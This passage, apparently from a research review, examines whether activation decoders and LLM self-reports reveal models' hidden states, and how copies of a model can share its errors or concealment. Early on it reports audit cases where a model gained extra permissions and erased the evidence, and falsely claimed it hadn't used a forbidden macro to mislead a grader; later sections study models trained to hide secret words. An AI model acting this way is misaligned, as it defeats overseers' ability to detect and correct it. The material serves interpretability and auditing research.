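Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this separation as an advantage. When asked whether it suspected a test, the target can reconsider the whole conversation and form a suspicion it didn't have before, or it can lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation and is trained to describe it fully, so it may reveal what the target would hide. But they acknowledge that the verbalizer can make its own inferences, and a full description of a state can still be wrong about what the state does.

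There is some evidence that descriptions contain information the target doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Some of the improvement may have come from the verbalizer's training, which began with summaries by a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

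### Motives in later audits

Anthropic still uses NLAs in the audits described in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned.

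In another case, Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro, a shortcut that expands into longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader.

Anyone can confirm from the script that the model used a macro and that the added line was false. But the claim about the grader describes the model's purpose, and reconstructing the activation can't confirm that. Šekrst and Geld would have auditors test such a claim by intervention before recording it as a finding. For example, an auditor could edit the grader out of the description, steer the model with the resulting difference in the reconstructed activation, and see whether it still added the false line.

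## Why a copy decodes better than a different model

The decoders in the previous sections all started as copies of the target model or of the model it came from. A researcher could instead train a different model to describe the same activations, but its descriptions are usually worse, even when it is larger. Whether the copy does better because it knows itself depends on what it has that a different model lacks.

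### The privileged access hypothesis

Li and colleagues turned the idea into a prediction, the privileged access hypothesis: a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They kept the target fixed and fine-tuned several explainers on the same questions about it. Writing $\mathcal{M}$ for the target, $q$ for a question and $T(\mathcal{M},q)$ for the right answer, training the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ minimises

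$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M},q)\mid q\big)\right].$$

The right answers came from measurements on the target, and never from the target's own account of itself.

| Task | Question | Source of the right answer | Does the explainer get a vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | What kind of text activates this direction? | A public database of descriptions | Yes |
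| Activation patching | What happens to the output if this vector goes in at this word? | Making the change and running the target again | Yes |
| Input ablation | What happens to the answer if the hint is removed? | Removing the hint and running the target again | No |

The target in the first task was Llama-3.1-8B. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many directions, each active on only a few inputs. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explainer received the direction in place of a word in its prompt and wrote the description.

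Li and colleagues then tested the explainers on full activations, which the explainers hadn't been trained on. They scored each description by having another language model use it to predict how strongly the vector would be active at each word of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Score on full activations | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
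|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 12.6 | Not reported |

A projection is a matrix that converts the target's vectors into vectors the explainer can use. Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama each had one, which Li and colleagues trained along with the rest of the explainer.

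Even an unmodified copy of the target scored 43.3 by self-patching, more than double Qwen's score after training. (This is a generous figure, because the researchers tried five scales for each vector and counted the best result.)

### Self-access or similar representations

One interpretation of these results is that the model has access to its own states and can describe what they mean because it uses them. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves explanations.

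The other reading is that the copy does well because its representations are similar to the target's. The same direction represents "French" in both, and the copy's later layers can already turn it into words. Qwen learned different directions in training, so it first has to learn to translate the target's directions into its own. For the 70B model, the projection alone has nearly 34 million entries for each layer of the target. On this reading, a different model with similar enough activations should do as well as the copy.

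Llama-3-8B comes close to testing whether the copy's advantage comes from being the same model as the target. It has the same architecture as the target and similar training, but its weights differ because Meta trained Llama 3.1 further on longer texts and more languages. If the advantage came from being the same model, Llama-3-8B should have lacked it, but it scored only 0.4 points lower than the copy, which is less than the standard error.

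Li and colleagues also increased the similarity directly. Before training the 70B explainer, they fitted its projection so that the target's converted activations resembled the 70B model's own activations on the same text. This gave the explainer no new access to the smaller target model, but it raised the explainer's score from 12.6 to 33.8, which is 57% of the way to the target's own score.

Qwen's scores also suggest that it learned a translation that worked for sparse-autoencoder features, the kind of vector it had trained on, but transferred badly to other vectors. On new features, Qwen scored 40.6 and the copy 45.1 by the same measure. On full activations, the gap grew from 4.5 points to 28.6. The copy also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own.

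Decoding quality doesn't depend only on representational similarity, though. When Gemma-2-9B described its own features, a language model judge gave the descriptions an average quality score of 43.5%. Descriptions of Gemma-2-9B's features by its instruction-tuned sibling scored 57.1%, and those by Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5%. The sibling's activations presumably differ slightly from the target's, but its better instruction-following evidently mattered more. This result is a direct exception to the hypothesis if "own" means the same weights.

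The evidence for the similarity explanation is still incomplete. The comparison covers only a few models, and Qwen started with a random projection, so it might have done much better with a pre-trained one. The 70B model stayed 16 points behind the target even with its better projection, perhaps because the projection aligned the two models poorly, as the similarity of 21.5% suggests. Overall, I don't think self-access is needed to explain the feature results.

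The same problem arises when researchers ask models about themselves. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models' stated judgments about pairs of sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. If a model can introspect, its judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, but some advantage would appear even without introspection, because every model is more similar to itself than to any other. They found that agreement between one model's judgments and another's probabilities rose with the similarity of the two models, and was stronger for models that differed only in their random starting weights. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than similarity would predict.

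### Predicting the target without reading it

Activation patching was meant to test whether an explainer can predict what a vector will do. The target, now Qwen3-8B, completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" from a list of options. The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer must predict whether the answer changes and to what. As the explainer, Qwen gave exactly the right explanation 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 54.1% of the time.

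Li and colleagues then trained another Qwen explainer without the vector. It was still right 59.9% of the time, more often than the Llama explainer that received the vector. Similarly, Llama without the vector scored 45.2% when predicting Llama's outcomes, while Qwen with the vector scored 41.7%. So a good part of the copy's advantage on this task doesn't come from reading an activation.

The input ablation task gives the explainer no activations to read. The target answers a multiple-choice exam question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer receives the same text and predicts what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time after training, while Llama predicted Qwen's correctly 58.1% of the time.

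Self-simulation is the likely explanation for this gap. The copy can work out its own answer to the question while ignoring the hint, and because its weights are nearly the same as the target's, that answer is usually the target's too. If Llama does the same, it gets Llama's answer. A translation problem can't explain the gap, because there is no vector to translate.

The copy had to learn to do this. Before training, Qwen gave exactly the right explanation only 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that removing the hint would change anything. The copy's advantage was smaller with Llama as the target, where Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Li and colleagues used only these two explainers, so they didn't test whether a sibling that usually gives the same answers would do as well as the copy.

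Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide some support for self-simulation. They found that a model's explanations can follow changes in its behaviour during training, even when the training labels still describe the original model. A model that had only memorised facts about the original would not do this. They then varied how often the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% of labels agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the original model's behaviour. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither well.

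### Giving an outsider the same evidence

A model might also predict itself well because it learned how it behaves from its training examples. To rule this out, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a test that later researchers have often reused. They trained one model, M1, to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations (self-training), and a different model, M2, to predict M1's behaviour from the same number and mix of examples (cross-training). If M1 still predicts its own behaviour better than M2 does, it seems to be using information that the examples don't contain.

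M1 predicted itself better than M2 did for every model that was tested. M1's training had slightly changed its behaviour, so M2 was trained on how M1 behaved afterwards, not on how the original model behaved.

M2 may still be at a disadvantage because it learns another model's habits from a limited number of examples. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, instead uses the actual behaviour of other models as the baseline. If their behaviour predicts the target's as well as the target's self-description does, the description contains little that is specific to the target.

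Two later studies reached opposite conclusions. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why, and the observer predicts its answer for a patient of a different age. They measured the benefit by

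$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two accuracies are the observer's with and without the explanation. An NSG (normalised simulatability gain) of 1 means that the explanation removed every error.

They then swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five families they tested, the model's own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, though the replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and that the models from other families didn't receive. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

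The outsider in this comparison had no training on the target, so it got less help than the outsider in Binder and colleagues' study. A model can also do well in this comparison without introspection. If it generally treats age as important in heart disease, it will tend to mention age in its explanations and to change its answer when the age changes, even if it never examines how it reached a particular answer. Another model that treats other factors as important will mention those instead.

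In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. In both directions, the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also found no consistent own-model advantage. They asked models to estimate how often a change to the prompt would change the answer, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. They did find an own-model advantage when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B.

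| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Outsider | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its behaviour in hypothetical situations | Trained on the same evidence | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Its answer without a hint | Trained on the same evidence | Yes, 7 to 25 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Why it gave an answer | Gave the same answer, no training on the target | Yes, 2 to 4 points |
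| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of varied prompt edits | Trained on the same evidence | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit changes its answer | Trained on the same kind of task | Only for some pairs |

### Why the results may differ

Karvonen and colleagues don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used the same two model families. They suggest that the effect may be fragile. Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a hint task, where Li and colleagues found a large one, though Binder's team tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that a model must learn the target's general habits before any private information can help. With hints there is little to learn, but with thousands of different edits, both models may still have been learning the habits when training ended.

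The copy's advantage may also depend on whether it can simulate itself. In the hint task, the answer is a single letter, which a copy can plausibly work out while processing the question. Karvonen and colleagues asked for a one-word answer about whether an edit would change how often some behaviour appeared across many long replies, and the model could hardly simulate all those replies first. If self-simulation isn't feasible, the copy and a different model both have to rely on general knowledge of how language models behave, and the copy's advantage disappears. This wouldn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no such advantage with hints.

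Differences in general ability may also hide a small advantage for the copy. Claude Opus 4.8, with no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models in Karvonen and colleagues' test. If a different but capable model can do that well from the transcript alone, private information may add little on this task. General ability may likewise have affected Zeng and colleagues' Llama result, since Qwen was the stronger model.

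### Labels that the text gives away

Some studies claim to have found introspection without comparing the model with an outsider. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two in which a model has to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one, a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The original researchers measured how strongly each belief was represented across the layers and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing some examples, the model had to name the group.

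Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the models' input embeddings, the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them. One probe received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For cases grouped by the strength of the known fact, it was right 50% of the time for Llama-3-70B and 57% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves.

The other study took its labels from directions in the model's activations as it processed sentences about right and wrong. Probes on the input embeddings again did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues took the labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. It apparently learned the labels from the text, even though they came from its hidden states.

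This criticism applies to some of the results above more than others. A cross-trained model receives the same text as the target, so the target's advantage over it can't come only from cues that any model could use. But Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access alone isn't enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They also require the model to represent its own states as states, a condition much like Lindsey's metacognitive representation. They regard Binder and colleagues' result as consistent with self-simulation, which would give privileged access without meeting this condition.

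### What the advantage means for self-report

Lindsey interprets the earlier self-prediction studies in a similar way. He accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are, and attributes this to its access to its own learned abstractions. He doesn't think it shows any explicit awareness of how the model works. A copy has the same abstractions, so it would have the same advantage even in a run unrelated to the target's conversation.

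Suppose a copy of Llama-3.1-8B receives the Eiffel Tower vector and outputs "French" more reliably than Qwen does. The copy has this advantage because it shares representations with the target, which is a good reason to build the decoder from a copy. But the higher reliability doesn't show that the answer is a self-report. Llama-3-8B would probably do about as well, and its answer would plainly be one model's description of another.

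Self-simulation is closer to self-knowledge. If the target predicts that it would still have quoted the price in euros without the mention of the tower, it may be using its own weights to make the prediction, which an outsider without those weights can't do. But the prediction is about what the model tends to do, so it can be correct even if the model has no access to the state that produced its earlier reply. Self-simulation also fails Song and colleagues' compute-based definition, for the same reason as self-patching.

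Self-simulation can also mislead an auditor. A decoder that answers by working out what it would do itself is accurate only as long as the target behaves the same way. If the target has learned to hide something since the copy was made, the copy may describe the model as it was before. If the decoder receives the target's text as well as its activations, even a correct answer could come from either source. The auditor can check by keeping the text fixed and swapping in activations from another run. If the answer stays the same, the decoder probably wasn't reading the activations.

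## Errors that a model and its decoder can share

A decoder that isn't reading the activations must answer from its prompt or its weights. A decoder that is a copy of the target starts from the target's weights, so whatever misled the decoder may also mislead the target when it reports on itself. An auditor comparing the two answers would then find that they agree, even though both are false.

Two sources have correlated errors if they are wrong together more often than they would be by coincidence. Writing $D$ for the event that the decoder is wrong about a hidden state and $S$ for the event that the self-report is wrong about it, the condition is

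$$P(D \cap S) > P(D)\,P(S).$$

The target and its decoder share an error only if both are wrong about the hidden state, not about the user. This happens if the target had inferred nothing about the user's nationality, but the decoder inferred "French" from the tower and the target did the same when asked.

### Answers that the decoder could have supplied

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much of a decoder's success could come from its own knowledge. (Belinda Li, who is behind the privileged access hypothesis, is a different researcher.) The tests used simple facts, for example that the currency of the United States is the dollar. The target processes a text that mentions the United States, and the decoder receives the target's activations and a question about the currency.

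The two decoders tested were an unmodified copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used as in Patchscopes, and a copy fine-tuned on the *LatentQA* data. Both were compared with a text-only baseline, in which the same model received the text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first twenty tokens.

| Fact | Fine-tuned decoder | Self-patching | Text only |
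|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

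The fine-tuned decoder never received the text, so it must have got "United States" from the activations. But it could then supply "dollar" from its own weights, as the baseline did. A right answer is therefore good evidence that the activations identify the country, but weak evidence that the target had represented its currency. The decoder did beat the baseline on the two questions about athletes, perhaps because the activations held extra information or because it had learned to answer briefly, which helps when only twenty tokens count.

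Millicent Li and colleagues also showed that this shortcut, which researchers call text inversion, works. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, its answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 61% for the fine-tuned decoder at the same layer. From a decoder that uses text inversion, an auditor gets the target's input text, which the auditor usually knows already, plus whatever the decoder associates with that text.

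### People the decoder has never heard of

To separate what the two models knew, Millicent Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the decoder lacked. They wrote biographies of imaginary people and interviews with them, then fine-tuned a Llama target on these texts. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The target then processed a text containing a person's name, and the decoder had to state one of that person's attributes.

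The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, each person's attributes fit what their name suggests. The second shuffles the attributes, so the name gives no clue to them. The third, called Fantasy, uses invented people with invented attributes, which no model could guess. The results for country of origin were as follows.

| Version | Fine-tuned decoder | Self-patching | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
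| Attributes fit the name | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other attributes mostly followed the same pattern. Self-patching reached 24% for sport and 27% for board game on the shuffled version, but it had one attempt per layer and there are few popular sports and games to guess from.

The decoder's wrong answers also followed a pattern. When the fine-tuned decoder read activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It was apparently recovering the name and answering from stereotype.

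A reverse test gives the clearest evidence of borrowed knowledge. The researchers taught the Fantasy facts to the decoder and left the target ignorant of them. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, since the target's activations couldn't contain the facts. The fine-tuned decoder averaged 27% over the six attributes, and self-patching averaged 37%. When both models had learned the Fantasy facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so whether the target had learned them made no visible difference. (This version had at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing among them accounts for part of all four figures.)

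These decoder errors are serious, but the target doesn't share them. If the target has learned that a person called Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy, it can answer "Italy" when asked, and an auditor would notice that the decoder's answer is "Egypt". The risk of a shared error is greater in ordinary use, where the target hasn't been trained on anything unusual and both models have learned the same stereotype about the name. A test that gives the two models different knowledge can show that the decoder is answering from its weights, but it can't measure how often this produces a false agreement.

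### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, whose training is much more varied than that of the *LatentQA* decoder. The original dataset isn't public, so they built their own, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. The target processed only "My name is" followed by a person's name. As in their secret-keeping tests, the oracle was made from the model as it was before learning the facts.

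On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an unmodified copy to about 14% for the full oracle. An answer such as cricket often fits only three to five of the hundred people, so the unmodified copy was probably close to guessing. The oracle's own knowledge couldn't help it, because the shuffling had broken the link between names and attributes, so the improvement must come from the activations. This contradicts the strongest reading of the earlier result, that decoders only report their own knowledge. But an auditor who relied on the oracle would still be wrong about six times out of seven.

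It isn't clear how much higher the score could have been. In the earlier study, a linear probe trained on the Fantasy targets' activations got only about 25% right. When Karvonen and colleagues questioned the targets directly, the targets answered over 80% of open questions correctly if these were in the style of their training, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. If a model can use a fact in only one format, that fact may not be present in the activations at a person's name.

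The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, the best result on the test, but the cause is unclear. Every mixture of training data gave about the same score on Haiku, so the varied training that helped the open models doesn't explain it. Haiku's oracle also differed from the others in several ways, such as having all its weights retrained, and Haiku may have learned the facts differently.

### Gaps that a copy inherits

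Some shared errors are omissions. Suppose that by layer 20 the target treats French-speaking Belgians exactly as it treats people from France. If two messages $x_1$ and $x_2$ lead to the same activation, then any decoder must respond to them in the same way:

$$h(x_1)=h(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; p(z\mid h(x_1),q)=p(z\mid h(x_2),q)$$

for every question $q$ and answer $z$. A decoder from another company would do no better than a copy. The target may do slightly better when asked in conversation, because it can attend to the words again, but if its weights draw the distinction nowhere, both accounts will lack it. As a description of the hidden state at layer 20, "French-speaking" would be right for both messages and "French" wrong for both.

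A different kind of gap occurs when an activation holds a distinction that the later layers never turn into words. An unmodified copy has the same layers, so it should have the same gap, though a linear probe could still find the distinction. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports an example of information that doesn't reach the model's answer. When asked whether anything had changed in its processing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every usable trial, so its AUC for detecting an intervention was exactly 0.5, the value for guessing. Its stated confidence in that answer had an AUC of 0.647, because it was lower when the researchers had intervened.

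*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar failure with an injected state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could decode it where the model formed its answer. Yet only one way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

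That last result suggests that fine-tuning can close such a gap, so a fine-tuned decoder may be able to report what the target does not. The results on yes-or-no questions about PersonaQA also support this. The oracles for Llama and Qwen answered these questions better than the fine-tuned targets whose activations they were reading. The oracles had been trained on many yes-or-no questions, while the targets had learned their facts from biographies. However, training can only help with distinctions that the examples cover, which excludes any that the people writing the examples haven't thought of.

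A copy can also inherit the model's answering habits. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles made from Qwen often say "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83, so its scores contained most of the information but its threshold was poor. If the target also leans towards "No", the two will agree on many questions without either answer depending on the activation. To guard against a related bias towards one position, Donnelly and colleagues gave the oracle their two options, evaluation and deployment, in both orders and averaged the results.

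### Gaps that training adds

A decoder can also acquire a gap that its starting weights didn't have. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave helpful hints without saying the word, and others refused to discuss it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers every time, and tested every oracle on every copy. They expected each oracle to specialize in the secret of the copy it was trained on.

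For the copies that gave hints and had no ordinary conversations mixed into their training, the results were the reverse of what they expected.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the hidden word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any secret-keeping model made it somewhat worse, and training it on a model with the same secret as the target made it much worse. This larger drop was specific to the shared word. When one target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the opposite. With targets that refused to discuss their words, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

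The missing word was still present in the oracle's own activations, where a linear probe could identify it far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the right word recovered more than for any other range of layers. They don't identify the mechanism, but a likely cause is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout the training activations while hardly any of the right answers concerned leaves. The oracle could then improve its training score by treating the word as background.

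For an auditor, this gap is worse than an ordinary mistake. The target won't name its word, and the oracle built for that target usually doesn't either, so nothing in the two answers would indicate a problem. The study covers one model and five words, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the gap is still a good reason to prefer an oracle trained on an earlier version of the suspect model.

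### Would a copy inherit concealment?

In that experiment the training activations came from a secret-keeping model. A decoder might also start from a secret-keeping model's weights. If $\Delta_{\text{secret}}$ is the change that taught the target to hide a word, such a decoder has the weights

$$W + \Delta_{\text{secret}} + \Delta_{\text{decoder}},$$

and the question is whether the last term undoes the withholding in the middle one.

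There is reason to expect some of the target's habit of withholding the secret word to survive decoder training. The question that Karvonen and colleagues ask their oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?", closely resembles the requests that the target learned to deflect. Decoder training rewards direct answers on about a million examples, which should weaken a general habit of refusing. But few of those examples are likely to call for the secret word, so they do little to weaken a habit of avoiding that word alone. An unmodified copy, which has had no decoder training, would keep the whole habit. Whether the habit affected its answers would depend on how closely its prompt resembled the conversations in which the target learned to withhold the word.

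A habit that depends on the situation, however, may not be triggered when the copy is describing a vector at a placeholder. The Claude Haiku 3.5 audit offers some evidence for this. Agents sometimes found the hidden motive with an autoencoder made from the altered model itself, so the autoencoder did not fully inherit the model's concealment. Measuring how much it inherited would require comparing it with an autoencoder made from the same model before the alteration.

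The question doesn't arise for decoders made before the split. The verbalizers in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* were made before it, but their success rate is measured as a share of token positions, so it can't be compared with the share of successful audits on Haiku.

Bersia and Gaintseva come close to testing directly whether an oracle inherits concealment, but they describe their oracle inconsistently. In one place it is a copy of the secret-keeping model, and in the training details it is an adapter on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. If the training details are right, their oracles never learned to conceal anything, and the drop to 35% comes only from the activations they trained on. A cleaner experiment would train four oracles, one for each combination of starting weights (ordinary or secret-keeping) and source of activations (ordinary or secret-keeping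 model). Comparing oracles that were trained on the same activations but started from different weights would measure inherited concealment.

Until someone has made that comparison, it is safer to assume that a copy may also withhold whatever the target had learned to withhold before it was copied. This concern isn't limited to planted secrets, because the earliest version an outside auditor can get is usually a finished chat model, which already has any reluctance that chat training produced.

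### How sure the decoder is

A decoder that could signal its doubts would do less damage when it erred. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether oracles can. A source is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. They measured the departure from this by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and computing

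$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, with average accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. A perfectly calibrated source would score 0.

The experiment used the secret-word task with twenty possible words, a hundred messages to the target and three ways of asking the oracle, which made 6,000 cases for each of four oracles. It compared several ways to estimate the oracle's confidence. The simplest was to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the same question twenty times with some randomness and take the share of answers that agreed. If the auditor had a list of the twenty words, the oracle could also score each one directly.

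| Oracle | Correct in its own words | Correct when scoring 20 words | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of agreement over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The models' stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. The calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, compared with 0.06 to 0.18 when confidence was measured by agreement among twenty answers sampled at the default level of randomness.

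Most of the wrong answers named none of the twenty words. The oracles wrote nothing, or wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle gave the right word the highest score when it had to choose from the list. The information had reached the oracle in those cases, but the oracle failed to put it into words.

Agreement between repeated answers can also serve as a filter. In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They then kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and in those the oracle was right 94.3% of the time.

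These methods detect an oracle's uncertainty, but an association that the decoder shares with the model may not produce any. If the decoder infers "French" from the tower, it may do so in all twenty answers. The secret-word task can't reveal this problem because the word never appears in the text, and an oracle without activations could be right only one time in twenty. A confidence level that corresponds to 90% accuracy on secret words may therefore correspond to much lower accuracy on questions the decoder can answer from its weights alone. An auditor would need to calibrate the decoder on such questions, which requires knowing what the target's hidden states contained when a plausible guess was wrong.

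### Measuring errors together

Most of the figures so far are error rates for one source. They limit how often two sources can be wrong together, but the limits are wide. If the decoder is wrong with probability $d$ and the self-report with probability $s$, then

$$\max(0,\,d+s-1)\;\le\;P(D\cap S)\;\le\;\min(d,s).$$

Choi and colleagues' published accuracies on gender don't show whether the decoder and the model tend to be wrong about the same users. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder was wrong about 53% of users, and the model's answer to an open question was wrong about 74%. Both could have been wrong about anywhere from 27% to 53% of users, and independent errors would give 39%. The errors could therefore be strongly correlated, unrelated, or tend to fall on different users.

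To choose between these, a researcher has to record both answers for every case. The decoder studies discussed here mostly compare total scores, and none of the results above includes the correlation between a decoder's errors and the target's own errors about the same hidden states. Millicent Li and colleagues have nearly the right kind of data. They compared their decoders with the text-only baseline using McNemar's test, which uses the cases where exactly one of two methods is right. Together with the two accuracies, the number of such cases also gives the number where both methods are wrong. But those errors were about currencies and constellations, and an auditor needs the same count for errors about hidden states.

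A joint error misleads an auditor only when the target and its decoder give the same wrong answer. If one refuses and the other guesses wrong, both have erred but they don't agree. Many of the target's failures on gender may be refusals, in which case the joint error rate would overstate how often the two falsely agree.

*Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its own state can displace the state that a probe is reading. A self-report and a reading taken after the question may therefore both describe a different state from the one before it. The decoder should get activations from before the question, since the question can't affect them, and the self-report would then have to be about that same moment.

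A model and its decoder can also make the same errors because the cases are hard, even if they share no weights. Some conversations contain so few clues about the user that two unrelated models would both fail on them. To isolate the effect of copying, a researcher could give the same cases to a copy of the target model and to an equally accurate decoder from another model family, then compare how often each one's errors match the target's.

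### How independent is a decoder from another family?

Until recently, decoders from other families were too inaccurate for this comparison. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral directly on Llama's activations, it answered 0% to 20% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact, while a Llama decoder answered 41% to 84%. Later systems add an adapter that translates one model's vectors into inputs for another. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found that, with this kind of adapter, a single Qwen3-4B decoder could describe activations from several families, though models were generally still better at decoding their own.

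Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reversed that order on one task. Their decoder first reconstructs the target's text from a single activation without seeing the questions, and a separate model then answers them from the reconstruction alone. An auditor can check the reconstruction before trusting the answers. After ordinary training, Llama scored 0.46 overall and Qwen3-4B 0.39 at decoding Llama's activations. The researchers then trained both decoders further to prefer reconstructions that supported correct answers and kept names and numbers, after which Qwen scored 0.62 and Llama 0.61. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as the target, Qwen scored 0.64 and Mistral itself 0.59.

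These scores have weaknesses. Qwen3-32B judged the answers and had also supplied the rewards in training. In over a third of the Qwen decoder's outputs for Llama, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. The task is also deliberate text inversion, since the decoder has to recover the input text. Still, a decoder from another family can now recover that text about as well as a copy can, so an auditor can use a reader with different weights without losing much accuracy.

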